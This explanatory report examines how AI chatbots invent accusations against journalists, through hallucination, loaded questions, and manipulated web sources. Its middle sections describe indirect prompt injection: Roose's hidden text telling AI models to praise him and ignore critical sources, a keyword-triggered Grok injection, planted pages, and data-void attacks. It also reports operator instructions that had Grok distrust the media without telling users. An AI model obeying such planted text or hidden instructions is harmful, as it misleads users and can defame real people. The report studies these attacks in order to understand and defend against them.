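Language models use grammar and word order as well as which words occur together, and a good model given a single court report can usually tell the reporter from the accused. Word association therefore only partly explains why a model would confuse the two, and something else must also have caused the error.

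German newspapers may have contributed to this. They often withhold a defendant's full name and write "a 54-year-old" instead, so the reporter's name may be the only full one in the article. One of Copilot's false answers gave Bernklau's age as 54 and another as 37, each with a different defendant's crimes, as though the model had put his name where the articles left out the defendant's.

The same kind of reversal happened to Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire. Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024) report in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals* that ChatGPT falsely described Hood as a convicted criminal. Hood was the whistleblower who had exposed wrongdoing at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. His name, too, would have appeared beside descriptions of other people's crimes.

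The false accusations against Bernklau match the trials he covered, which is strong evidence that his court reports were somehow involved. The rest of the explanation is inference. Thorne writes that the articles "must presumably" have been in the training data. Bernklau also suspects his court reporting, but he had no access to Copilot's workings.

It is also unclear whether the accusations came from memory. Bernd Korz, alugha's chief executive, pointed out on the German programme that Copilot combines results from Microsoft's Bing search engine with ChatGPT. According to *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, Copilot cited web sources, most of them unrelated videos, when a writer there asked it about Bernklau after the story broke.

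Copilot may therefore have fetched some of Bernklau's court reports and misread them while answering. Asking the same question many times with search switched off would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but none of these accounts describes such a test.

### Microsoft's attempts to remove the claims

Prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. The false claims disappeared after a Bavarian state data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they returned three days later.

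A temporary block would explain this. If Microsoft had filtered certain answers without changing the underlying model or the search results, the false claims could return as soon as the filter failed or someone worded a question differently. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and the reports don't say what it changed.

By late September 2024, Copilot's answer had changed to explain the error and state that Bernklau was not guilty. Thorne wrote that Microsoft had engineered this as an automatic response. The Decoder offers another possible explanation. Copilot's corrected answer drew on a report by the German broadcaster SWR, and Perplexity, another company's search chatbot, gave a similar answer from the same report. News coverage may therefore have corrected Copilot's answer through web search, with or without a special instruction from Microsoft.

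That November, Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick reported that Microsoft had not responded to a demand from Bernklau's lawyer to stop the false claims. Bernklau told them that Copilot and ChatGPT now blocked his name completely. He believed the companies did this because they could not remove the false information from their models. In May 2026, the German broadcaster DW published Ibrahim's *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (2026), which notes that Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed.

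Blocking a journalist's name stops the accusation but also hides the journalist's real work. Bernklau had been trying to check, more or less, whether readers could find his culture blog through a chatbot, and after the block they no longer could.

### Questions that assume a scandal

Bernklau typed only his name and town, so his wording didn't invite an accusation. In February 2024, the American journalist Matt Taibbi asked Gemini a more loaded question: "What are some controversies involving Matt Taibbi?" He described the answers in Racket News' *I Wrote What?*.

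Gemini answered with a list that included the false claim that critics had faulted him in 2010 for an article with an inaccurate statement about a conservative donor. When he asked for details, Gemini named a Rolling Stone article that did not exist and falsely added that other journalists had disproved it and that he had published a correction.

When asked further questions, Gemini invented more articles. It created what Taibbi called "both scandal and outraged reaction" by making up an offensive passage in something like his style, then making up complaints that the passage was antisemitic.

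A question about a journalist's "controversies" implies that there are some, and few documents in the training data would list a person's controversies and then report that there were none. "No" is also not an easy guess, as it would be for a yes-or-no question. A model that has to name a controversy is in much the same position as one that has to name a birthday, and far more of the possible answers are false than true.

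Taibbi's follow-up, "When was Matt Taibbi accused of inaccuracy in 2010?", assumed even more, because it was worded as if Gemini's invented accusation were real and only the details were missing. That was a natural way for him to check the claim, but it also repeated the accusation in the text from which Gemini predicted its next answer.

Gemini's earlier answers fed into its later ones. It first used "Compton Pledge" as the name of an activist group that Taibbi had supposedly linked to the donor. Taibbi had never heard of it. The phrase then reappeared in another invented article as a promise that he had supposedly urged a real Black investor to make, and Gemini falsely claimed that critics had condemned him for racial stereotyping. Kalai and colleagues mention "snowballing", in which errors build on earlier errors, among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have identified.

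Taibbi does not report asking a neutral question such as "Who is Matt Taibbi?", so how much of the result came from his wording is unknown. Gemini also mixed its inventions with real material, including accurate quotations from critics of his books, so a reader who checked only those quotations would have trusted the rest.

Before asking Gemini about himself, Taibbi had asked it the same question about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It declined both times, with an identical reply that suggested Google Search, but it answered the question about Taibbi with invented accusations. The matching replies point to a rule covering politicians, though Taibbi had no evidence from inside Google. If there was such a rule, it had little to do with how much reliable information was available, because Clinton and Trump are two of the most heavily documented people in the world.

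Taibbi also suggested that political bias might have affected the answers. A single conversation cannot show that, and a model guessing in response to a loaded question could have produced the same inventions. Google sent him the same statement it had given Hasson.

### False claims with false sources

A user can make a question more leading by citing a source for the accusation, as in "According to a media watchdog, she invents quotations. What else has she done?" Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) tested how such citations affect models' answers about general knowledge in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*. They collected 82,000 false statements, such as a wrong year for the founding of the Backstreet Boys. They presented each statement alone, with a randomly chosen false citation, and with a false citation that suited the topic. The percentages below show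 how often three models hallucinated in response.

| Model | False statement alone | With a random citation | With a suitable citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

GPT-4o mini did best on the plain statements, but its error rate rose the most when a citation was added. A false citation seems to have made it much more likely to accept a false statement.

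The real effect may be smaller. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers, and in a separate test it identified hallucinations correctly only about 75% of the time. It could not look up sources and sometimes marked an answer as a hallucination because the citation was implausible. Some of the increase may therefore come from GPT-4.1 marking answers as hallucinations because of the citations the researchers had added. All three tested models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

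Even so, the result is worrying for journalists, because hostile questions about them often cite a source. A reader who has just seen a politician call a story false may name the politician in the question. The politician really did call it false, which makes the premise still more persuasive, even if the story was accurate.

### How often models invent claims about people

The Bernklau and Taibbi cases show that chatbots have produced such accusations, but not how often, because nobody counted the other journalists who looked themselves up and found nothing wrong.

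Nguyen and colleagues recently measured unsupported answers in ten models. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions. The best model did so on 11% and the worst on 41%.

Two of the three question sets supplied text for the model to read, but the text lacked the answer or part of the evidence for it. This resembles a web search that returns a reporter's articles but nothing about her. But the 27% is an average over all three sets, so it does not show whether having text to read helped.

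These models are far smaller than the ones behind the main commercial chatbots, which probably do better. But Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even the leading models did not reliably abstain from answering, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning consistently fixed this.

Neither their questions nor those of Mao and colleagues measured false claims about named people, with or without search. The birthday and dissertation examples concern a real person, and all six answers were wrong, but Kalai and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. None of these studies measured how often models make false claims about journalists.

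Measuring how often a model invents serious accusations would take a large sample, because they are probably rare. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 falsely accused a reporter of misconduct. A researcher who checked 300 answers would have about a 74% chance of finding no false accusations (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), and would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Yet if people asked a million questions about reporters, about 1,000 of the answers would contain a false accusation.

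The sample would also need to include little-known reporters as well as famous ones, since the evidence on names suggests that models treat them differently. Researchers would have to ask each question in neutral and loaded forms, with search on and off, and check every damaging claim by hand. They would also need to count refusals, because a chatbot that declined every question about journalists would make no errors but would fail to provide even basic facts, such as where a reporter worked.

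Existing tests also rarely check for statements that mislead without being false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 tests of misleading output from language models. All 50 covered fabrication, but only nine checked whether a model leaves out important information. Three touched on technically true statements that mislead, and none made them its main focus. A chatbot could pass nearly all of these tests and still write that a reporter "has faced questions over sourcing" when someone had only once asked her about a source.

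## How web sources and operator instructions shape the verdict

A chatbot that searches the web can look up where a court reporter works instead of guessing, but it is harder to find out whether she is reliable. The few pages that discuss her reliability may come from someone with a grievance or someone trying to influence chatbots. The company that runs the chatbot may also have told it which sources to distrust.

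### From search results to verdict

Suppose a user asks whether the reporter can be trusted. The model may search for her name plus "accuracy" or "criticism", and those words already favour pages that criticise her. Software then splits the pages into passages and selects the ones closest to the question. A common method represents the meaning of the question and of each passage as lists of numbers, q and d, and calculates

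similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. A forum post titled "Can we trust her?" may therefore score higher than a prize citation that never mentions trust. The score does not depend on whether the post is true. Search engines also use signs of a page's standing, such as how many other sites link to it, but these help less when very few pages mention the journalist.

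A smear can influence the verdict more when few pages discuss the journalist. Suppose the model reads up to five passages, drawn at random from different pages about a journalist's reliability. If 200 pages discuss a famous columnist and one is a smear, the model has a 2.5% chance of reading the smear (5/200), and would read four other passages with it. If only three pages discuss the court reporter and one is a smear, the model reads all three, and the smear makes up a third of its evidence. Real searches aren't random, and a question about scandals would make the smear more likely to appear.

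A chatbot may also treat a website's claims about its own owner as true. Justin Elliott, a reporter at the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, found an example in 2026 while checking a businessman's companies before publishing a story. One company's website said, apparently falsely, that the company had more than 850 employees and six oil-storage hubs worldwide. ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) reports that Elliott and his colleagues found dead phone numbers, executives with no trace online, and signs that someone had built the site that year with a $2.99-a-month AI tool. Google's AI Overview, a machine-written search summary, still presented the company as genuine and listed it among the "notable recipients" of an award.

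Even an accurate article can mislead once a chatbot has shortened it. An article about a minister's complaint against a journalist might give the allegation in its second paragraph and the press regulator's dismissal of it in its last. If the software selects only the earlier passage, the model doesn't receive the dismissal. A model that receives both may still shorten them to "her reporting has drawn a complaint", which is true but omits the outcome.

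Early tests found many errors of this general kind. In early 2025 the BBC asked popular chatbots about the news, using its own articles as sources where possible. More than half of the answers had significant problems, and the chatbots altered or invented more than a tenth of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles, according to Columbia Journalism Review, an American magazine about the press. The magazine also gave Grok-3, then the newest model from Elon Musk's xAI, quotations from 200 news articles and asked where each came from. Grok-3 identified the right article 21% of the time and never declined to answer. Current systems probably do better, but a chatbot may still credit a reporter with somebody else's article, which can harm her even when every page involved is accurate.

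### Kevin Roose and the hidden text

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, published an account of a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. The story spread widely. For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots in which other chatbots seemed oddly hostile when his name came up, according to a later article of his excerpted on Longreads, a site that recommends long-form journalism. More than a year after the Sydney story, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing, how it felt about Roose. It produced several bitter paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

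In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Roose suggested that models trained on coverage of Sydney had learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot, and so "saw me as a threat". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a powerful AI that punishes its enemies for eternity.

The web developer Baldur Bjarnason rejected this idea. He argued that a model that produces hostile words about Roose is only imitating hostile comments about him on the internet. Both explanations trace the answers to text about Roose in the training data, but Bjarnason's needs fewer assumptions because it does not require a model to recognise a threat. However, he gave no count of such comments, and neither man tested his theory.

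Readers would have been more likely to send Roose an insult than a dull summary of his career, so the screenshots don't show how common the hostility was. The question to Llama 3 was also leading, since it asked how the chatbot felt. A better test of whether the Sydney story caused the hostility would have been to compare answers about Roose and other technology columnists from models trained before and after the story.

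In 2024 Roose set out to improve the answers. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that experts advised him to place favourable information on websites that AI systems often use as sources. He added text to his own website, invisible to human visitors, asking AI models to describe him as known for high ethical standards and friendly relationships with chatbots, and to ignore any sources that suggested otherwise. The text ended with a deliberately false claim, made as a joke, that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. A string of apparent gibberish followed, containing fragments such as "amazing". This was presumably one of the coded messages that The Decoder mentions.

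The Decoder reported that after a few days, chatbots began to praise Roose and repeat false information he had planted. The speed suggests that they found his hidden text through web search, because developers usually take months to train and release a new model. If so, the text did not change the associations already in the models' weights, and a chatbot that praised him could still have insulted him when web search was off.

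Roose writes on his current website that the experiment "worked, sort of." He made several changes at once, so it cannot show which of them worked. An improvement after he added favourable text also does not prove that his Sydney article had caused the hostility.

Hidden messages can work because fetched pages reach the model in the same text as the operator's instructions. The model can therefore follow a sentence on a web page as if it were an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described a post on X that paired an instruction with an invented keyword. Anyone who used the keyword in a question to Grok got a haiku praising a particular company. An unusual surname could plausibly serve as the keyword, and the instruction could ask for criticism instead of praise.

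### Thomas Germain's planted page

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed in February 2026 that a web page can mislead a chatbot without hidden text. He published an ordinary article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had let him use their names. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the false ranking as fact, Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

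His choice of topic made the test easier. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures for searches on the topic were a flat line, so his page had almost no competition. A search for a real reporter would usually find at least her articles and a staff biography, but those pages might not address her honesty. A planted page that did could be the only one to match the question.

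Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest, also made up. The chatbot she tested still named Germain. He thought this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then written about his claim, even though the BBC article described it as false. The same thing could happen to a reporter who publicly denies an accusation, because her denial adds another page linking her name to the accusation.

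A denial can also correct the answer. On 25 February an anonymous reader commenting on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, shared a reply from Grok that described Germain's article as deliberately fake. During the Scientific American interview, however, the host searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, the subject of a second page Germain had made up, and Google's AI Overview still presented his fictional officers as real.

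### Whether planting still works

Chatbots sometimes use planted pages in their answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test with ten invented, harmless topics. Researchers published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN, then asked ten AI search tools three questions per topic every day for a week. For one topic, an invented abstract concept, 76 of the 210 answers cited the posts and 73 repeated a distinctive detail from them.

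Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most broadly, while DeepSeek cited none. One topic failed because the tools apparently misread its name. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four tools that search the English-language web cited the abstract concept within the week, but most other topics did not catch on.

The researchers used a generous standard, counting a topic as a success if even one answer cited a post or repeated a planted detail. They also avoided sensitive claims and did not test accusations against real people. A chatbot that accepts an imaginary concept might still reject such an accusation.

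Attackers can improve their chances of misleading a chatbot by using words that no other page contains. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examines attacks on "data voids", subjects with little or no coverage. In one scenario, an attacker spreads an invented term so that people will use it in questions to a chatbot. In another, the attacker attaches a false detail to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. Someone could likewise invent a name for a scandal that never happened and circulate it alongside a reporter's name. Even a well-known reporter might be vulnerable, because no reliable page about her would contain the scandal's invented name.

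Some organisations pay to plant web content on a large scale. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, published in October 2026, describes a website for a fake American think tank that produced a hundred reports in nine days to influence what chatbots wrote about Israel. An advertising firm that received nearly a million dollars through Israeli government subcontracts created the site. The campaign promoted political arguments, but the same methods would work for attacks on reporters.

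According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google has since updated its spam policies to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers, although it calls this a clarification of existing rules. Enforcement is difficult because planted text can look like any other post. Search Engine Journal reports that one research team tried excluding user-written pages, screening pages with a language model, and checking finished answers for unsupported claims. None of these stopped the attack without making the results worse for users. The team did not test the most widely used research tools, including ChatGPT's and Gemini's.

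### What Grok's operator wrote about the media

The operator can influence the verdict after the search as well, by telling the model how to treat what it finds. Grok is the best-documented example because xAI has published many of its system prompts. Fortune (2025), Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, and The Decoder reported these instructions from 2025:

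| Date | Instruction to Grok | What xAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources stating that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Withdrew it after users noticed, and blamed an employee who had acted without approval |
| May | Do not automatically defer to mainstream authority or media | Added a stronger warning in July |
| Early July | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Temporarily rolled back the prompt after Grok published antisemitic remarks |
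| 11 July | Do not blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media | Restored an earlier prompt on 15 July |

The early July version also told Grok to look for sources representing all parties. That is sensible, and so is some caution about opinion columns. But the published lines warned about bias in the media and not among politicians or companies, whose complaints make up much of the criticism of reporters online. Willison noted that the sentence about media bias came with another, "No need to repeat this to the user." Someone who asked Grok about a columnist would not have known that it started from an assumption of bias.

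Musk had complained of Grok "parroting legacy media", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so the instructions match his stated views. Their effect on answers about journalists is less clear. The antisemitic remarks may have had another cause, since xAI blamed them on different instructions, some of which were missing from the prompts it had published.

A single chatbot answer is weak evidence about a prompt. In February 2025 Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok-3 made the unsupported claim that The Information, a technology news site, was "garbage" like most older media. Columbia Journalism Review reported that when NBC News repeated the test, Grok-3 called the site a "well-regarded tech news outlet". Other instructions or an earlier conversation might have influenced the answer Musk got, or the difference might have been chance.

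Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. The Decoder found no instruction to do this in Grok's official prompt. If a user had asked about a reporter whom Musk had attacked, such a search could have returned the attack as evidence. xAI soon added an instruction that answers must not stem from Musk's or the company's stated beliefs. In March 2026, Musk and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" chatbot (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). That slogan describes a political position but isn't evidence of what the current prompt contains about the press.

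### The Grokipedia entry on Charlie Savage

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. A language model writes its articles and decides which changes to accept. In January 2026 Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter who covers national security and legal policy, looked up his own entry. He found that its basic facts were right and more detailed than Wikipedia's, but its passages about controversy and political bias contained made-up claims. He listed these claims in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*.

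The Grokipedia entry falsely stated that a National Review writer had accused Savage in August 2020 of quoting selectively from a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement. It cited a Times article of 30 July that did not exist, and the lawyer did not plead guilty until 19 August. In the real dispute, Savage had criticised the National Review writer, who conceded the main point and corrected it, and one of the entry's footnotes linked to that concession.

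Another passage reversed a dispute, falsely claiming that the Washington Examiner had demanded a retraction from Savage. According to Savage, he had demanded corrections from the Examiner, which changed one of the two statements he objected to and added an editor's note. These reversals resemble Copilot's statements about Martin Bernklau, which linked the right names and events but got people's roles wrong.

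A third passage started from genuine criticism. Charles Dunlap, a Duke University law professor and former military lawyer, had written in a post that Savage's book *Power Wars* paid too little attention to military lawyers, and had called it "essentially a polemic". But he also wrote that he did not think the omission showed any bias against the military. Grokipedia left out that qualification and cited the post to support a claim Dunlap had not made, that Savage was biased in favour of the Obama administration's security policies.

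Savage concluded that Grok had a "programming mandate" to present a conservative viewpoint and invented material when it could not find enough. The direction of the errors and Musk's description of Wikipedia as an extension of legacy media propaganda both fit this explanation. But Savage had not seen Grokipedia's instructions, and the known Grok prompts were for the chatbot, not for Grokipedia.

The errors could also have arisen without a political mandate. A heading such as "Controversies and Criticism" has much the same effect as Matt Taibbi's question about his controversies, because the model has to put something under it. Savage's real disputes were with conservative outlets, so a model that confused who had criticised whom would produce conservative critics. Comparing his entry with those of reporters at conservative outlets would help to distinguish the two explanations. If their entries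 also contained invented criticism from the right, that would support Savage's explanation of a political mandate, while invented criticism from the left would suggest that the heading caused the errors.

In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026), Savage described how a reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont then asked Grok to correct the entry, citing Savage's blog post. Grok rejected the request as too vague and the post as a potentially biased source. It was hard for Savage to prove that the imaginary article did not exist, because no independent publication had any reason to report that.

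Belmont tried again, challenging a single claim and citing a Justice Department press release that showed the date of the guilty plea. Grok deleted the claim, and this time called Savage's post reliable because it came from the subject of the article. Savage then submitted requests himself and eventually got most of the false claims fixed or removed. Neither of his posts mentions a reply from xAI. Columbia Journalism Review could not reach the company for *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), which found that Grok was by then proposing more than three-quarters of Grokipedia's edits. xAI now calls itself SpaceXSI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) cover both Grok and Grokipedia.

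A reporter who found similar errors a few months later would not have got them corrected. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that Grokipedia had processed any suggestion after 24 April, and counted 13,002 waiting for a decision in August. Other chatbots use Grokipedia as a source. A March analysis they cite found about 356,000 citations of it across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. When one of those citations supports a judgement about a journalist, the reader gets a working link to a real page, but another language model wrote the page.

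## Whether a model can judge a journalist fairly

The made-up disputes in Charlie Savage's Grokipedia entry show how badly a model can judge a reporter when nobody checks its sources. A better-designed system might do much better, and it would be useful because reporters make mistakes and the people those mistakes hurt have few quick remedies. An editor may refuse to print a correction, and a lawsuit can take years. A reader who wonders whether a court reporter is careful would have to compare hundreds of her stories with court records. In an afternoon, a language model could read everything she has published.

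*Design Sketches* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, outlines a tool of this kind. Software would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample of the claims in them into facts, predictions and promises. A model would check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim and could open the scoring behind it. Forethought estimated the cost at between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person, which is cheap if many readers use the same assessment.

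Forethought's examples are pundits, politicians and chief executives, who mostly speak for themselves. A court reporter mostly passes on what other people said. If a witness lies and she quotes the witness accurately, the testimony is false but her report is correct. A tool that counted every false statement in her articles against her would penalise her for accurately reporting what was said in court.

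Forethought also warns that people might delete statements that have aged badly, or stick to dull ones that are sure to be right. On controversial subjects, there may be no agreed truth to score against. Forethought considers it "probably essential" that outsiders can audit the method.

### What a fair verdict would need

A fair verdict on a reporter would use stated criteria and cite the articles behind each criticism, so that anyone could check the criticism. The same conduct would get the same verdict regardless of the reporter's apparent politics. She would also have a chance to reply before readers saw the verdict.

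NewsGuard, a company, rates news websites by stated criteria. Its journalists and editors score each site from 0 to 100, and a site with 60 points or more counts as reliable. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists the nine criteria, which include regularly correcting errors, avoiding deceptive headlines and disclosing who owns the site. A publisher that disagrees with its score can at least argue about a particular criterion. But the criteria are for outlets, and a court reporter has no control over her newspaper's owners or how it labels its advertising.

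A chatbot that answers "Is she reliable?" usually gives no criteria. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining the word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini marked 32% of those as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick marked 35%.

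False warnings matter more when most outlets are reliable. Suppose 90 of 100 outlets are reliable, and a model wrongly flags 35% of those while correctly flagging nine of the ten unreliable ones. It would issue about 41 warnings, about 32 of them against reliable outlets.

Giving the model criteria seems to help. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts based on professional fact-checkers' criteria, then combined the models' answers into a rating for each outlet. These ratings were considerably more accurate than those from strong existing methods. Vague questions may therefore cause some of the problems with chatbot verdicts, and an operator could fix those questions fairly easily.

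### Judging the work or the masthead

A model that cites a reporter's articles may still have based its verdict on something else. Loru and colleagues also gave models only a site's web address, with none of its text. They measured agreement with the experts by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Without the outlet's homepage, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models had evidently learned much of what they needed from the outlets' reputations during training. Reputation is decent evidence about a famous newspaper, but it provides little evidence about a regional court reporter.

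Outlet names also affect how models judge individual stories. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet labels, asking which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. Telling models to disregard the source made little difference.

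Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, ran a similar test with screenshots. They placed the same articles under different mastheads and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, whether each came from a credible, trustworthy news source. The model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" averaged 6.32 under the New York Times masthead and −4.59 under the National Enquirer's. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, the chance of "Yes" would be about 99.8% for the Times and 1% for the Enquirer.

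The question was about the source, so the model had good reason to use the outlet's name. Its ranking of the eight outlets was close to that of professional raters. The more worrying finding is that the masthead could outweigh signs of poor reporting. Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article, one well sourced and one with obvious warning signs. The model still tended to rate the bad version as credible when it appeared under a respected masthead. Overall, the masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content.

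Adding a named author did not have this overriding effect. Neither team asked models to rate reporters, but the results suggest that a model might judge a reporter largely by her employer. It would then rate a careless reporter at a prestigious paper above a careful one at a tabloid, and it could change its verdict on a reporter who changed jobs even if she worked the same way as before.

### Warmer words for one side

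*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (David Rozado, March 2025) reports the best-known test of whether chatbots treat public figures on the left and right alike. Rozado gave 20 conversational models neutral prompts about 290 people, such as a request for the most important facts about them. The people included presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, Western political leaders and American journalists. Each model answered 15 prompts per person, for a total of 87,000 answers. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored each answer −1 if it was negative about the person, 0 if neutral and +1 if positive.

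On average, the chatbots wrote more warmly about left-of-center figures than right-of-center ones. Models that had only been pretrained showed a much smaller gap in the same direction. Later training may therefore have widened the gap, though Rozado cautions that pretrained models often write incoherently, which could hide a larger gap in those models.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them. The main result pools journalists with politicians and judges, so it doesn't show whether chatbots treated left-leaning and right-leaning journalists differently. Rozado took the journalists from a Politico list of influential political reporters, sorted by their perceived politics, so the sample would not include a court reporter at a regional paper, for example.

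Accurate answers can produce a gap in sentiment between journalists on the left and right. Suppose a chatbot described ten journalists on each side, all neutrally except for two on the right, whose papers it correctly said had retracted major stories. If GPT-4o mini scored those two answers −1 and the rest 0, the right would average −0.2 and the left 0, although every sentence was true. A chatbot that invented one scandal about a journalist on each side would show no gap. To find unfair treatment, a researcher would have to check whether the claims are true or compare journalists with similar records.

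The scoring model could also have contributed to the gap. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences and asked seven models whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named. Only the name changed, so the answer should have stayed the same. They measured how much it varied with

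inconsistency = (1/m) × [H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₘ)]

where m is the number of sentences and H(Yᵢ) is the entropy of the labels that sentence i received, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is zero if every name gets the same label. It is one bit if half the names get "positive" and the other half "neutral".

Every model was inconsistent in all six languages tested. On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians on the left and in the center, and more negative ones to those on the right and far right. One of the seven models was GPT-4o mini, Rozado's scorer, so it may have rated equally warm text differently depending on whom the text described. But the experiment supports his broader finding, because the models leaned in the same direction with the wording held fixed.

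Elbouanani and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by replacing the politicians' names with fictional ones. An operator could do the same for journalists by removing the byline and masthead before a model assesses an article. That might not work for famous stories, which a model could recognise from its training.

Loru and colleagues came closer to measuring actual errors because they could compare the models' verdicts with expert ratings. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the six models wrongly marked right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than left-leaning or centrist ones. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects the training data, where right-wing vocabulary often appears alongside misinformation, rather than a partisan preference. Whatever the cause, a careful reporter at a conservative paper may be misjudged. Someone who rejects NewsGuard's ratings could still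 dispute which verdicts were wrong.

Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences for particular outlets explain part of the apparent left-leaning skew in the news they choose. Accounting for those preferences substantially changed the conclusions about the models' political bias. A model that favours a left-leaning paper may be responding more to the paper's prestige than to its politics.

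Work on political bias in 2026 has addressed somewhat different questions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) assesses models' political stances using politicians' social media posts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) had models label attitudes towards 30 topics and found that telling a model to adopt a political persona usually made its labels less accurate. This is a reason for operators not to give a political persona to a chatbot that will judge reporters. No one appears to have repeated Rozado's test on the chatbots of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

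Models may show commercial as well as political favouritism. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers added one line to the system prompt, telling each model either its true identity or, falsely, that it was a competitor's model. Each model favoured the company it was told it belonged to. The researchers did not ask about reporters, but a journalist who investigates AI companies has some reason to distrust what their chatbots write about her.

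### Objection's AI tribunal

In April 2026 a start-up called Objection began selling AI-generated verdicts on news reports. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, had organised the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy lawsuit against the gossip site Gawker. The lawsuit ended in a $140 million jury award and Gawker's bankruptcy. The billionaire Peter Thiel secretly paid for the lawsuit and later invested in Objection.

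SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*, from an American news site, describes how Objection worked. For at least $2,000, a customer could challenge any public statement, however old. Objection notified the author, who could correct the statement or send evidence for it. Human investigators, some of them former CIA or FBI staff, gathered more evidence with the help of an AI program. A "jury" of language models from several companies then ruled on whether the statement was true. The ruling was binding if both sides had agreed to arbitration. If the author declined to take part, Objection still published a non-binding ruling.

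Objection also gave reporters a numerical trustworthiness score called the Honor Index, according to Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*. Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter learned about his score on 21 April, when an Objection employee emailed him. Michael Sackler, a film financier from the family behind the drug company Purdue Pharma, had paid to challenge a sceptical article Baum had written about him five years earlier. The employee warned that the outcome would affect Baum's score, Baum recalled in an account excerpted in beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*.

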